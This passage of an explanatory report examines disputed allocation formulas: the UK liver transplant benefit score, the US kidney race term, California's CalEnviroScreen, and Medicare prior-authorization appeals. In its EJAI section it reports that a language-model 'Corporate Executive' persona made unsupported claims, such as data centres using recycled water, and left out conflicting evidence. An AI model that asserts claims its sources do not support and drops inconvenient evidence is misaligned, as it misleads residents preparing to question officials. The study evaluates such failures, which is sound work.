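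The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10–11% before the scheme and has since varied between 6% and 12% from one yearly group to another, so in the worst year patients did slightly worse than under the old rules. The pandemic disrupted the scheme for part of this time, and for over three months in 2020 centres could give these livers to any patient in urgent need. The early improvement was probably real, but it hasn't continued every year.

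### The effect of age

Critics at the Edinburgh transplant unit and elsewhere examined how the score treats younger patients. They ran it on the blood results and ages of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the unit had assessed over two decades, and on some artificial data. The table gives the median in each age group. UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity, and patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list.

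| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with one, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients were no sicker by the usual measure, but their scores were almost twice as high. Some could expect a liver offer even if their disease was too mild to qualify them for the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD (a score of liver disease severity) above 60. Schemes in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe didn't favour patients by age in this way.

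Almost all of the gap comes from the predictions of survival *without* a transplant. If older people with the same blood results do die three times as fast, the score is directing livers to the people in most danger, and some of them would die if it ignored age. The critics also reported that death rates had evened out across age groups since the scheme began, which suggests that older patients had been worse off before.

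The critics warn, however, that biases in the waiting-list records may make the predictions wrong. One likely source of bias is that doctors used to give livers to their sickest patients first. The record of a very sick young woman then ends with her transplant and doesn't show how long she would have lived without it. A model has to estimate that, and its estimates may be poor for the patients who most needed help. Better statistics could settle some of this disagreement, but not whether a liver should go to the person closest to death or to the one who would gain the most years of life.

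The score also leaves out everything about a patient's life except its length, including what they suffer while waiting for a transplant. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, includes the experiences of four people who had received transplants. One waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but sleep on the sofa. Another itched so badly day and night that she could barely sleep or wash and feared psychiatric detention. Someone who had a transplant at 27 had secretly planned to end their life if things got any worse. Four accounts can't show how common such suffering is.

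### From a letter in *The Lancet* to a formal review

The first public challenge to the formula came in March 2023, when five researchers who could calculate with it published a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* about "implausible algorithm output" for patients with liver cancer. They defended the letter that July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023), a reply to their critics. The patient groups understood that NHSBT had adjusted the formula to correct an unintended consequence for people with liver cancer, but two years later they were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

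NHSBT can change the formula quickly. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it set one factor, whether a patient was in hospital, to zero for people without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant. NHSBT made this change after its monitoring committee and a group of liver specialists had discussed it, so a committee's judgement can overrule a statistical result. The plans for the monitoring committee included doctors, a lay member and someone from a patient group.

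The software has also changed by accident. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which for eight days affected how many patients appeared on the lists for offers. A patient passed over during that time could not have discovered the fault from her own blood results.

By 2025 NHSBT was reviewing the whole scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped with the review, published an explanation for patients of need, utility and benefit. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) then invited patients and their families to fill in a survey in March. The joint response followed in April and attracted 103 signatures from patients and the public in a week. According to the invitation in PSC Support's *NLOS*, NHSBT presented its draft recommendations on 23 September at a one-hour webinar for charities and a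 90-minute webinar for patients, families and the public.

PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts. Doctors typically diagnose it in people in their twenties or thirties. *NLOS*, PSC Support's reply to the draft, shows how far the review had moved towards the patients' position.

| What the seven groups asked for in April | What the draft recommended, as PSC Support reports it |
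|---|---|
| Peer review and a clear account of the calculation | A simpler design, and a tool for working out scores |
| Quality of life as part of the decision | A score based on need that includes measures of quality of life |
| A review of the weight given to age | No use of age "as an unadjusted variable" |
| Continued monitoring, with patients involved | Further monitoring and refinement of the scheme |

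The draft also proposed a way to appeal a patient's priority, a request the joint response had not included. This is a much better result than most consultations produce. The patient groups may not have caused it, because doctors had been making some of the same criticisms for two years.

The recommendation on age rules out only its use as an unadjusted variable, so a new formula could still use age in some corrected form. Quality of life will be difficult to measure, since both the review and PSC Support accept that nobody has a validated way to do it for this purpose. A poor questionnaire could give patients who describe their symptoms well an unfair advantage over those who say little.

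Patients have no vote on changes to the formula. The British Liver Trust explains that the recommendations go to NHSBT's medical director and senior managers, who make the final decisions. Patient groups saw the original plans only in 2014–15, after a working group had chosen the benefit score as the best option. In the review, they could comment earlier and on more of the scheme, and they could name the weights they objected to.

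Recommendations don't help patients until someone changes the software. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) staff were still examining what effect the recommendations would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, who heads NHSBT's transplant statistics, would lead the next phase. An Ian Rowe was also among the five people who wrote the letters in *The Lancet*. If he is the same person, a critic of the formula is now helping to replace it. Manas gave no date for the new formula.

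PSC Support has reason to worry about delay. According to the draft, NHSBT's own advisers had agreed earlier adjustments to the scheme, but these had waited more than five years. The charity blames this partly on unsuitable computer systems and wants those adjustments made before the new scheme or alongside it. It also asks NHSBT to let local doctors keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new score has been shown to be fair. Some of its members got their transplants through this discretion, so removing it first would take away patients' main way around a formula that everyone agrees needs changing.

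### An appeals panel that can't change a score

The UK has a national appeals panel for liver transplants, which decides whether people with unusual illnesses may join the waiting list but doesn't reconsider how the formula ranks people already on it. The panel approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received between 2011 and 2020, or 86%.

Patients can't appeal themselves. A doctor at one of the seven transplant centres fills in a standard form, and the panel's chair checks whether the case is suitable. Each of the other six centres then has one vote, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. The members discuss cases by email or telephone and usually decide within five working days, or within 12 hours if the patient needs a liver immediately. Appeals for these urgent patients succeeded more often than others (93% compared with 80% among adults). The appeals that the panel rejected were mainly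 for older patients with cancer.

The approvals seem to have been sound. Of the 118 adults who won, 95 had a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. Of the other 23, ten became too ill after joining the list and two died waiting, because approval brings no extra priority. Even after a successful appeal, the 32-year-old woman in the example could still rank below every older patient.

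The high success rate is also weak evidence of how easy it is to appeal. Doctors filed about 15 cases a year, while more than 1,100 people joined the list in the year before the scheme began. Nobody has counted the patients who asked their doctor to appeal and were refused, or who never heard of the panel. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026) still allows appeals for people whose conditions are not listed.

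In principle, the score itself can be appealed. In the United States, the National Liver Review Board considers requests for exceptional scores and can raise one patient's score without a change to the formula. *Further enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*, a proposal from UNOS, the organisation that runs much of the American transplant system, would give the board more guidance on patients with cysts in the liver and add a special team for children's appeals.

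Such a procedure would be harder to run fairly than the British panel. A successful appeal over the score pushes other patients down the list, and they never learn of the hearing. Centres that write persuasive appeals could win livers for their own patients. Giving standard extra points for certain diagnoses, as the draft suggests, would reduce this risk because everyone with the same condition would get the same extra points. PSC Support adds that patients must be able to see and understand their scores before an appeal can work.

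### How American hospitals gave waiting time back

A dispute over a kidney formula in the United States went further than the British one, because it ended with a form of compensation for patients whom the old formula had disadvantaged. The formula, also a plain statistical equation, estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, mostly from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. A version that laboratories used widely from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so the same test result produced a higher estimate of kidney function. Its developers had found that Black participants had higher creatinine levels, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

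This affected transplants because waiting time counts heavily in the ranking, and adults can start to build it up when their estimate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. Suppose a woman's estimate without the race term is 20 and falls by 2 points a year. Her waiting time can start today if she is white. If she is Black, the laboratory reports 23.2, and that number won't fall to 20 until her estimate without the race term is about 17.3. She would therefore start about 16 months later than a white woman with the same blood tests.

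Medical students and doctors campaigned against the race term, and some hospitals dropped it on their own. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without it. The national transplant network barred hospitals from using race in kidney function estimates in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required every kidney transplant programme to look for Black candidates whose waiting time would have started earlier under a race-free formula, and to apply for the lost time on their behalf. Programmes had a year to do this, and thousands of people moved up the waiting list as a result.

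Hospitals had to search their records and inform the patients, who didn't have to prove that the formula had wronged them or even know about it. This is a far better remedy than an invitation to appeal, which would have helped mostly the people who read their letters and had a doctor willing to file. It still missed some patients. A person who rarely saw a doctor might have no old blood test to show when her kidneys had reached the threshold, and people who had died waiting got nothing. Candidates of other races also fell behind those who had regained time, through no fault of their own, though they could hardly claim a right to places they held only because of the old formula.

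Changing the formula reduced its accuracy. The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function somewhat in Black patients and overestimate it in others. The task force accepted this to stop treating people differently by race, which is a social category and a poor guide to a person's body. Age is a harder case because older livers and older patients do differ physically from younger ones. A liver score that ignored age might lose information that could save someone's life.

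The American remedy also can't simply be copied for livers. It gave kidney patients back lost waiting time, which counts towards their ranking, but waiting time doesn't count for most British liver patients. When NHSBT replaces its formula, it could instead run the new version on its stored records, find the patients still waiting whom the old one ranked much too low, and tell them and their doctors. It is harder to decide whether those patients should also get extra points, since moving them up the list would move others down who may be sicker today. PSC Support's proposal would at least require someone to decide, because it asks NHSBT to identify disadvantaged groups before the new scheme starts and give them suitable extra points.

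### Expertise, allies and data

The same British organisation also announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rule had placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times as long.

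| Rule | Who challenged it | What they needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score, cancer | Doctors and researchers | The ability to run the formula on test cases | NHSBT adjusted the formula |
| Liver score, age | The same critics, then seven patient groups | Records of 1,808 patients and a comparison with other countries | A recommendation, with no date for a new formula |
| Heart queue, children | Doctors and families | Waiting times for children and adults | Higher priority for children |
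| Kidney formula, race | Medical students and doctors | A published equation and old blood tests | No race term, and restored waiting time |

Anyone can understand a rule that puts children behind adults in a queue, and a parent can object to it without a statistician. The kidney formula is harder to understand, but its race term was a single published number, so a student with a calculator could show its effect. The liver score is harder still, with 28 inputs, two models and interactions between factors. The patient groups complained in April 2025 that the weights were unclear, and they relied on the Edinburgh researchers for their main argument about age. With a public calculator, they could have tested the formula themselves years earlier by changing only a patient's age.

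Even with a calculator, patients would need data on many people to show that older patients get more livers than they should, or that younger ones die as a result. A high score for one invented 64-year-old doesn't show either. NHSBT holds the national records, so its critics had to work with records from one hospital. NHSBT could publish each year how long patients of different ages and diagnoses wait, how many die and how many become too ill for a transplant. It already reports much of this for the list as a whole.

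Doctors were among the challengers in each of these cases. Patients brought experiences that the data didn't contain, and their numbers made the problem harder to ignore, but no group of patients changed a formula alone, partly because doctors sit on the committees and can read the models. A complaint that no doctor supports may therefore never become a proposal. Charities for particular diseases can find that support, but a person whose liver failed through drinking may be less willing to campaign in public, even though a bad formula could harm them just as much.

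Patients who stand to lose from a change also need a say in it. If age counts for less, some patients in their sixties will wait longer, and none of the seven groups in the joint response exists to represent them. NHSBT should run the proposed formula on past patients and publish, for each age group and diagnosis, how many would have received a liver, how many would have missed one and how many would have died. Older patients would then see the effect on people like them in time to object.

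## Do environmental screening tools leave residents to judge for themselves?

Environmental screening tools rank places by combining measurements of pollution with facts about the people who live nearby, and officials use the ranking to decide which areas get money or inspections first. A patient waiting for a liver has a doctor who can question her score, but nobody in particular has the job of questioning a neighbourhood's score. Residents get no letter about the result, so they have to find their area on a map and judge for themselves whether its colour matches what they see and smell outside.

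### How California scores a neighbourhood

California first published its screening tool, CalEnviroScreen, in 2013. It gives one score to each of about 9,100 census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) maintains the tool and released the current version, 5.0, on 1 July 2026, according to its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026).

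The formula is plain arithmetic and involves no AI. August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, describe 23 indicators in four groups:

- exposures (E), with eight indicators, such as ozone, diesel soot and pesticide use
- environmental effects (V), with six, such as contaminated sites and hazardous waste
- sensitive populations (S), with four: asthma, heart attacks, diabetes and low birth weight
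- socioeconomic factors (C), with five, such as poverty and unemployment

For each indicator, a tract gets a percentile, which is the percentage of tracts with a lower value. E, V, S and C are the averages of the percentiles in each group. The tool then calculates

Pollution: P = (E + 0.5 · V) / 1.5

Population: Q = (S + C) / 2

Score = (10 · P / 82.39) · (10 · Q / 96.71)

where 82.39 and 96.71 are the highest values of P and Q in the state. Each factor therefore runs from 0 to 10, and the score can't exceed 100. Environmental effects count half as much as exposures because a waste site nearby shows that pollutants are present, which is weaker evidence of harm than polluted air or drinking water.

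Suppose a tract called Dockside lies next to an old shipyard. It averages 55 for exposures, 70 for environmental effects and 80 for each of the two population components. Environmental effects get half weight, so its pollution figure is (55 + 35) / 1.5 = 60. Its population figure is 80. Scaling each figure so that the state's highest value is 10 gives 7.28 and 8.27, which multiply to 60.2. A real tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno, scores 60.41, which puts it in the top 5% of the state.

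### What a high rank is worth

California raises money by auctioning permits to emit greenhouse gases, and state law reserves at least 25% of it for the most disadvantaged communities. KPBS's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker* (2026) reports that these communities include the highest-scoring quarter of tracts and have received at least $5.8 billion since 2015. A state press release, EIN Presswire's *California publica CalEnviroScreen 5.0 para identificar y priorizar a las comunidades afectadas*, gives a figure of $9.2 billion, which also counts projects for other priority groups, such as low-income households. Officials also use the scores to target enforcement and clean-up. The state housing department's Opportunity Map reuses some of the indicators, so a mistake in one can also affect housing decisions.

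A high score doesn't automatically bring funding, because the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) decides separately which tracts count as disadvantaged. In 2022 it kept every tract from its 2017 list, regardless of their new scores. In 2026 it proposed to designate the highest-scoring quarter of tracts under CalEnviroScreen 5.0, areas identified with version 4.0 in 2022, and tribal lands. CSAC's *CalEPA Releases Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation for Public Comment* gives 14 August as the deadline for public comments.

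Reyes-Velarde (2026), in *California's pollution ranking tool just dropped Bay Area neighborhoods—and their funding*, reported that some San Francisco Bay Area neighbourhoods had fallen in the state's pollution ranking and risked losing clean-up money. If CalEPA adopts its proposal, a neighbourhood that qualified under version 4.0 would keep its status despite a lower score. One that was on the 2022 list only because it had qualified in 2017 might not, depending on how CalEPA interprets the proposal's wording. A neighbourhood that has never been on the list would get no protection, even if it is just as polluted.

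### How far does the ranking depend on the formula?

The weights limit how much any single hazard can matter. Clean-up sites are one of six indicators in a group that makes up a third of the pollution figure. A contaminated shipyard that moved Dockside from the bottom of that indicator to the top would add only 5.6 points to a pollution figure of 60. Diesel soot, one of eight indicators in the heavier group, could add 8.3. Adding an indicator also reduces the influence of the others in its group. Version 5.0 added diabetes to the three existing measures of illness, so asthma now makes up a quarter of that group instead of a third.

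Percentiles also limit how much an extreme hazard can raise a tract's score, because a tract can't rank higher than first, however dangerous its worst site is. August and colleagues chose percentiles partly for this reason. They want the score to identify places with many burdens, and they trust the order of the data more than the exact distances between values. This is sensible when measurements are rough, but it does little for people whose main worry is one very dangerous site.

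Multiplying pollution by population also affects which tracts rank higher. Suppose one tract has 9 for pollution and 3 for population, and another has 6 and 5.5. Multiplying gives 27 and 33, so the second tract ranks higher, but adding would give 12 and 11.5 and rank the first higher. August and colleagues defend multiplication with research showing that pollution does more harm to people who are already vulnerable. In one study of older women, for example, the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. That supports treating the two factors as interacting, but it doesn't show that they interact as strongly as the formula assumes, where raising a tract's population factor from 3 to 9 triples its score.

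In 2024, Benjamin Huynh and other researchers at Johns Hopkins University examined choices like these in version 4.0. According to KPBS, they found the tool subjective enough that certain communities could be losing billions of dollars. Huynh said that developers who make such choices are "implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't", even if they have no personal bias.

August and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is sensitive to which indicators they use and how they combine them, and that critics fear political manipulation, but reply that the method is public, simple to reproduce and open to comment. This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, since anyone can recalculate the scores under a different formula. But it doesn't help a tract just below the cut-off that would be above it under an equally reasonable formula. OEHHA could publish, for each tract, how many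 of a set of reasonable formulas would put it in the top quarter, much as the health service with ten fall-prevention formulas could tell a patient how many would recommend a visit. CalEPA could then look more closely at the borderline tracts.

### The missing diesel at Hunters Point

Bayview–Hunters Point is a San Francisco neighbourhood next to a former naval shipyard contaminated with radioactive material and toxic chemicals. In January 2026, OEHHA released a draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0, and the score of one Hunters Point tract fell sharply. In *WHAT IS 'GREEN' ABOUT HUNTERS POINT?*, Washington (2026) objected that the map showed less diesel pollution although there had been no major reduction in truck traffic or industry. He argued that the measurement had been removed, not the pollution.

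He and other commenters were right to suspect the diesel figure. OEHHA checked the data and found that the draft had accidentally left out some diesel sources. One of them, construction and mining equipment, had produced most of the tract's diesel pollution in version 4.0. The draft had also left out a large producer of hazardous waste because its address was wrong. OEHHA corrected both mistakes before the final release, along with errors in the data on fine particles and clean-up sites that other comments had revealed.

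The residents only had to notice that the result was implausible and reach someone who could check, without finding the missing equipment themselves. This is close to the low standard that Huang and Grote propose for starting a review. The residents could also comment on a draft. If OEHHA had published only a final version, their objection might have waited until the next version.

Objections to the formula itself were much less successful. OEHHA said that changing the weights or adding factors outside its current framework was "not feasible" for version 5.0. It will consider the weights when it evaluates climate data for version 6.0, starting in 2027. Versions 4.0 and 5.0 were released five years apart, so a community that disputes the formula may have to wait years for an answer.

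The tract's score also fell for a reason that correcting the data didn't remove. Its population has doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thinks that wealthier people have moved into new housing there. Suppose the same thing happens in Dockside and its population figure falls from 80 to 50. Its score falls from 60.2 to 37.7, although the pollution hasn't changed and the original residents are no richer or healthier. OEHHA acknowledges this problem. On the online map, it now marks tracts whose scores have fallen sharply and advises users to look at local information as well. The warning is useful to officials willing to look further, but it doesn't raise the tract's rank.

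Averages can hide poor residents even where nobody has moved. Brown and Wu (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 overlooks San Francisco*, report that the data miss burdens on tenants of the city's single-room-occupancy hotels. OEHHA agrees that the tool can't show differences within a tract and recommends using local knowledge alongside it. This is good advice, but a funding programme that accepts only tracts in the top quarter has no obvious way to follow it.

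Some of the inputs are also much harder to check than the formula. In tracts whose centre is more than 10 kilometres from an official monitor, the fine-particle figure comes entirely from a machine-learning model that uses satellite, weather and other data. Residents who own air monitors could compare their readings with the estimate, but the state's air agency doesn't currently use such readings in the data it supplies to OEHHA.

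### Who designed version 5.0?

OEHHA worked with eight environmental justice organisations between 2024 and 2025, before the public saw a draft of the new version. Their proposals helped add the two new indicators, diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution such as oil wells and gas stations. The groups also discussed cancer, a major concern for them, but agreed with OEHHA that the available local estimates didn't reflect the specific cancer risks in disadvantaged communities. CalEPA says OEHHA then held seven public workshops on the draft.

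Although the design was joint, OEHHA describes itself as the "ultimate decision-maker" throughout. As with the smoke reports in Pittsburgh, residents could supply evidence and ideas, but officials decided what to do with them. Some commenters wanted rural northern California and Native American tribes to have a larger part next time. Others objected that local governments and regulated industries had been left out of the early work, though both could comment on the draft.

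Participation probably improved the tool, and the corrections at Hunters Point are strong evidence that public comment can catch errors. The evidence that participation gives communities power over the formula is much weaker. The groups helped choose what the tool measures, but the weights, the multiplication and the use of percentiles stayed the same.

### What happened to the federal map?

Procedures for correcting a score don't help residents if the agency withdraws the whole tool. Californians can at least argue with the office that runs their map, but Americans elsewhere relied on EJScreen, a similar national tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Community-driven data science practices* (2026) cites a post by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, reporting that the EPA had removed EJScreen from its website by November 2025.

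Researchers can still get a 2024 edition of the EPA's data from Harvard Dataverse, a public archive for research data. Residents can use this copy to look up their area and check old claims about it, and the EPA can't take it away again. But the copy goes out of date, as the doubling of the population in one Hunters Point tract shows. No government office will correct a wrong address in it, and officials have no duty to take it into account, so the community loses much of its influence over decisions.

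California's tool is better protected because state law requires CalEPA to designate disadvantaged communities, but the law doesn't guarantee any particular formula. A neighbourhood group that depends on CalEnviroScreen should download the data and method with each release so that it can show what changed, even if the state later withdraws an older version.

### Settling on an answer too early

A screening map can show that an area is already polluted, but August and colleagues warn against using CalEnviroScreen to predict the effects of a proposed project. Residents who face such a proposal also need other evidence. Many now face proposals for data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. Raleigh, in North Carolina, paused approvals of certain large data centres for six months on 6 October 2026, and several nearby counties had already adopted their own pauses.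 Supporters expect jobs and tax revenue, while opponents worry about water, electricity bills and noise.

Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a tool to help residents prepare for these disputes. They first asked ten people without expertise in environmental justice to look up facts, check companies' environmental claims and make a recommendation about a fictional data centre expansion. Five had a map and a collection of documents, and the other five also had a chatbot that could explain the measurements and summarise the documents.

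Both groups tended to settle on an answer before examining the evidence. People with only the map filled gaps with what they already believed, which the researchers call assumption-driven closure. One assumed that data centres would reduce unemployment because they "hire a lot of people nearby", although nothing on the map showed this. People with the chatbot usually asked a question, accepted the answer and moved on to the next question. One said they looked at the documents "a lot less" because of the chatbot. The researchers call this authority-driven closure, and it resembles automation bias among clinicians. The chatbot did correct some misunderstandings, such as one participant's idea of what "water stress" meant. Ten people are too few to show how common either habit is, but the habits call for different remedies, because the map users needed to see what information was missing and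 the chatbot users needed a reason to check the answers.

### How EJAI presents the evidence

EJAI starts with a map of American data centres and of environmental and social conditions in each county. Clicking on a county shows residents' comments from public meetings next to the official figures. The user can then ask questions in a chat. A language model, GPT-4o mini, chooses which figures, documents and comments to retrieve, then writes a short answer with citations that the user can open to read the original passages. Labels show whether a source is, for example, a company report or a resident's testimony.

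If the sources can't answer part of a question, EJAI adds a statement about the missing data. A resident of Orange County, North Carolina, might ask how a data centre would affect her water and her electricity bill. The answer could include local worries about water and a note that there is no evidence about bills at this site. She could then ask the county to get that information before it votes.

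The user can also call on two invented characters, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive. Both receive the same evidence, and the second can see and answer the first. EJAI then summarises in a table where they agree, where they differ and what information is missing. The developers gave the characters opposing priorities so that their disagreement would stay visible, and the tool itself avoids recommending a decision.

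Its evidence is lopsided. Of its 107 documents, 77 are reports and disclosures from six technology companies, while 19 come from advocacy groups and other institutions. The 44 public comments come from only three counties. Even accurately cited claims can reflect this imbalance, because companies publish more than residents do.

### The test with 21 questions

The researchers checked EJAI's answers to 21 questions they had written from themes in public comments. Without the characters, the answers contained 128 factual claims. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found support for 98.4% of them somewhere in the retrieved evidence, but a source cited in the same sentence supported only 89.1%. For the simplest questions this share fell to 77.3%, so a resident who opened the citation for a simple fact would fairly often not find it there.

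GPT-4o, the judge, was probably too lenient. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, found support for 90.6% of the claims. In a sample that people also checked, GPT-4o rejected 3.8% of the claims, the human raters 9.5% and Astra 13.5%. The true share of supported claims therefore probably lies between the two models' figures. EJAI did better when the researchers withheld evidence that a question required, flagging the gap in 32 of 33 cases. But the researchers wrote the questions with their own documents in mind, so residents' questions could expose gaps that this test missed.

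The characters, especially the Corporate Executive, made the answers less reliable. GPT-4o found 20 unsupported claims in the answers with characters, 14 of them from the executive. One was that data centres use "recycled water for cooling", which none of the retrieved sources supported. A resident who believed this might drop a justified question about the local water supply. The executive also left out evidence that conflicted with its priorities, and on its own it covered only 23 of 27 parts of the questions.

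When the characters debated, they recovered most of the missing evidence and covered 26 or 27 of the 27 parts. But by Astra's stricter standard, roughly one in six of their claims in the debates was still unsupported. Astra also found a smaller difference between the characters when each answered alone, with 13 of the executive's 77 claims unsupported and 8 of the advocate's 75. Residents therefore shouldn't treat the advocate as the reliable one, even if they agree with it.

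### Did people check more?

Fifteen non-experts then imagined living in a county with a proposed data centre and prepared for a public meeting. Each spent eight minutes with the map and documents alone, eight with an ordinary chatbot added and eight with EJAI. The order varied, and each turn used a different county. After each turn they wrote down a recommendation and a question for officials. The researchers recorded them thinking aloud and counted certain kinds of remark.

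| What the researchers counted | Map only | Ordinary chatbot | EJAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a claim | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Accepted a claim without checking | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Met or noticed conflicting perspectives | 5 | 15 | 29 |
| Met or used local testimony | 74 | 71 | 47 |
| Weighed costs against benefits | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Noticed that evidence was missing | 37 | 17 | 15 |

The first two rows are encouraging because people checked more and took less on trust with EJAI. One participant doubted a claim about jobs after seeing that the evidence came mainly from Google. But Pačes-Wiles and colleagues state that these counts "are not findings". A language model divided up the transcripts and suggested the labels, which a researcher reviewed, and the totals depend on how the model divided them. With only 15 participants, a few unusually careful people could account for much of the difference.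 Since EJAI added several features at once, we also can't tell from the study whether the missing-data statements, the characters or something else led people to check.

The other rows are less favourable. Local testimony came up much less often with EJAI, perhaps because the invented characters drew attention away from residents' own words. People also noticed missing evidence less often with either chatbot than with the map alone. This may mean that the chatbots answered their questions. It could also mean that fluent answers make gaps harder to notice, a problem EJAI's missing-data statements are supposed to counter.

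People checked the map much less than the chat. One participant said its figures "felt, like, official", and another took them at face value because little on the screen showed where they came from. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues therefore recommend giving maps the same visible sources, dates and methods as AI answers. If the draft map at Hunters Point had listed the kinds of diesel engine behind each figure, a resident might have seen at once that construction equipment was missing.

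Participants disagreed about the characters. Some found them helpful for rehearsing an argument between neighbours at a meeting. Others called them stock characters or thought they had reached their conclusions before looking at the evidence. One participant wanted a neutral resident, since many affected people may know nothing about data centres. Another took agreement between the characters as a sign that a claim was true, which is a mistake because both use the same model and evidence. Two opposed characters can also give the impression that a company and its neighbours have equal power.

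Many participants still made careful recommendations. They called for a delay, further study, or approval on conditions such as publishing the amount of water used. One wanted to wait until residents with limited English had been heard, because the testimony seemed to come only from English speakers. But the participants were all fluent in English, the proposals were invented, and each session lasted about an hour. Residents facing a real data centre would have more time and stronger feelings, and some would have jobs or property at stake.

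EJAI also doesn't connect residents with the officials who decide. A resident can use it to prepare a question about water, but she has to take the question to the meeting herself, and the county board can ignore it. The researchers plan to test the tool with affected residents and say that linking it to the official process would require partnerships with local governments or community groups. A county that has paused approvals to write new rules could start by accepting residents' questions in writing and publishing its answers before it votes.

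## Who appeals, and what happens when they do?

American health insurers must consider an appeal when they refuse to pay for a treatment, whereas a county board can ignore a resident's question about a data centre. Many insurers must also report how often appeals succeed, so health insurance provides unusually good figures on how many people use a right to challenge decisions and what they get from it.

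### Out of 1,000 refusals

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. About 33 million of them get it through Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. Almost all of these members need their insurer's approval before certain treatments, a step called prior authorization. In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%), according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

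The table gives these figures per 1,000 refusals. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for only a few services, and its last comparable appeal figures are from 2022.

| | Nobody appealed | Appealed, refusal stood | Appealed, refusal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 885 | 22 | 93 |
| One Medicare Advantage insurer, Kaiser, 2024 | 984 | 8 | 8 |
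| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 936 | 46 | 18 |

The people who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused, so 80.7% can't be read as the share of all refusals that are wrong. They may have stronger cases, or a doctor whose staff have time to write letters. The UK's liver appeals panel also approves most of the cases it hears, but doctors choose which cases to send. KFF adds that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a document missing from the first request.

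The 885 unchallenged refusals weren't necessarily right either. If all of them were, insurers made at most 93 mistakes in 1,000 refusals. If they resembled the refusals that people appealed, the number would be about 807. Appeal figures alone can't narrow this range much, but two details suggest that 93 is too low. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the success rate stayed above 80%. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have dropped noticeably, unless insurers were also refusing different things. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won about a quarter of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment but won nearly two-thirds of those appeals, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that the refusals were sound.

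An insurer or regulator could have a clinician reread a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, to estimate how many were wrong. If 40% of the sample were wrong, about 354 of the 885 unappealed refusals probably were too, nearly four times as many as the appeals had corrected. The sample could also show which patients don't appeal. Insurers currently report appeals only as totals for each of their government contracts, so nobody can tell from those figures whether poorer or sicker people appeal less often.

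KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures for the largest insurers, from 2025. They refused 12% of non-urgent Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The insurers didn't have to report how many people appealed, so nobody can repeat the calculation per 1,000 for that year. Appeals succeeded less often in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes (47%), and in plans bought on the US federal insurance marketplace (43%).

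Automatic review may explain part of this difference. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything. The other two kinds of plan have no automatic review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal. The comparison is rough because the plans cover different patients and treatments, but an agency with its own decision-support system could copy this rule.

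None of these figures isolates decisions that insurers made with AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or refuse using AI. Without that information, a high success rate on appeal shows that something is wrong with the first decision or the paperwork behind it, but not whether software contributed.

### A contractor that earns money from refusals

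In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, brought AI and more prior authorization into traditional Medicare through a pilot programme called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The pilot covers 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain and synthetic skin for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state a private company uses AI to help review the requests.

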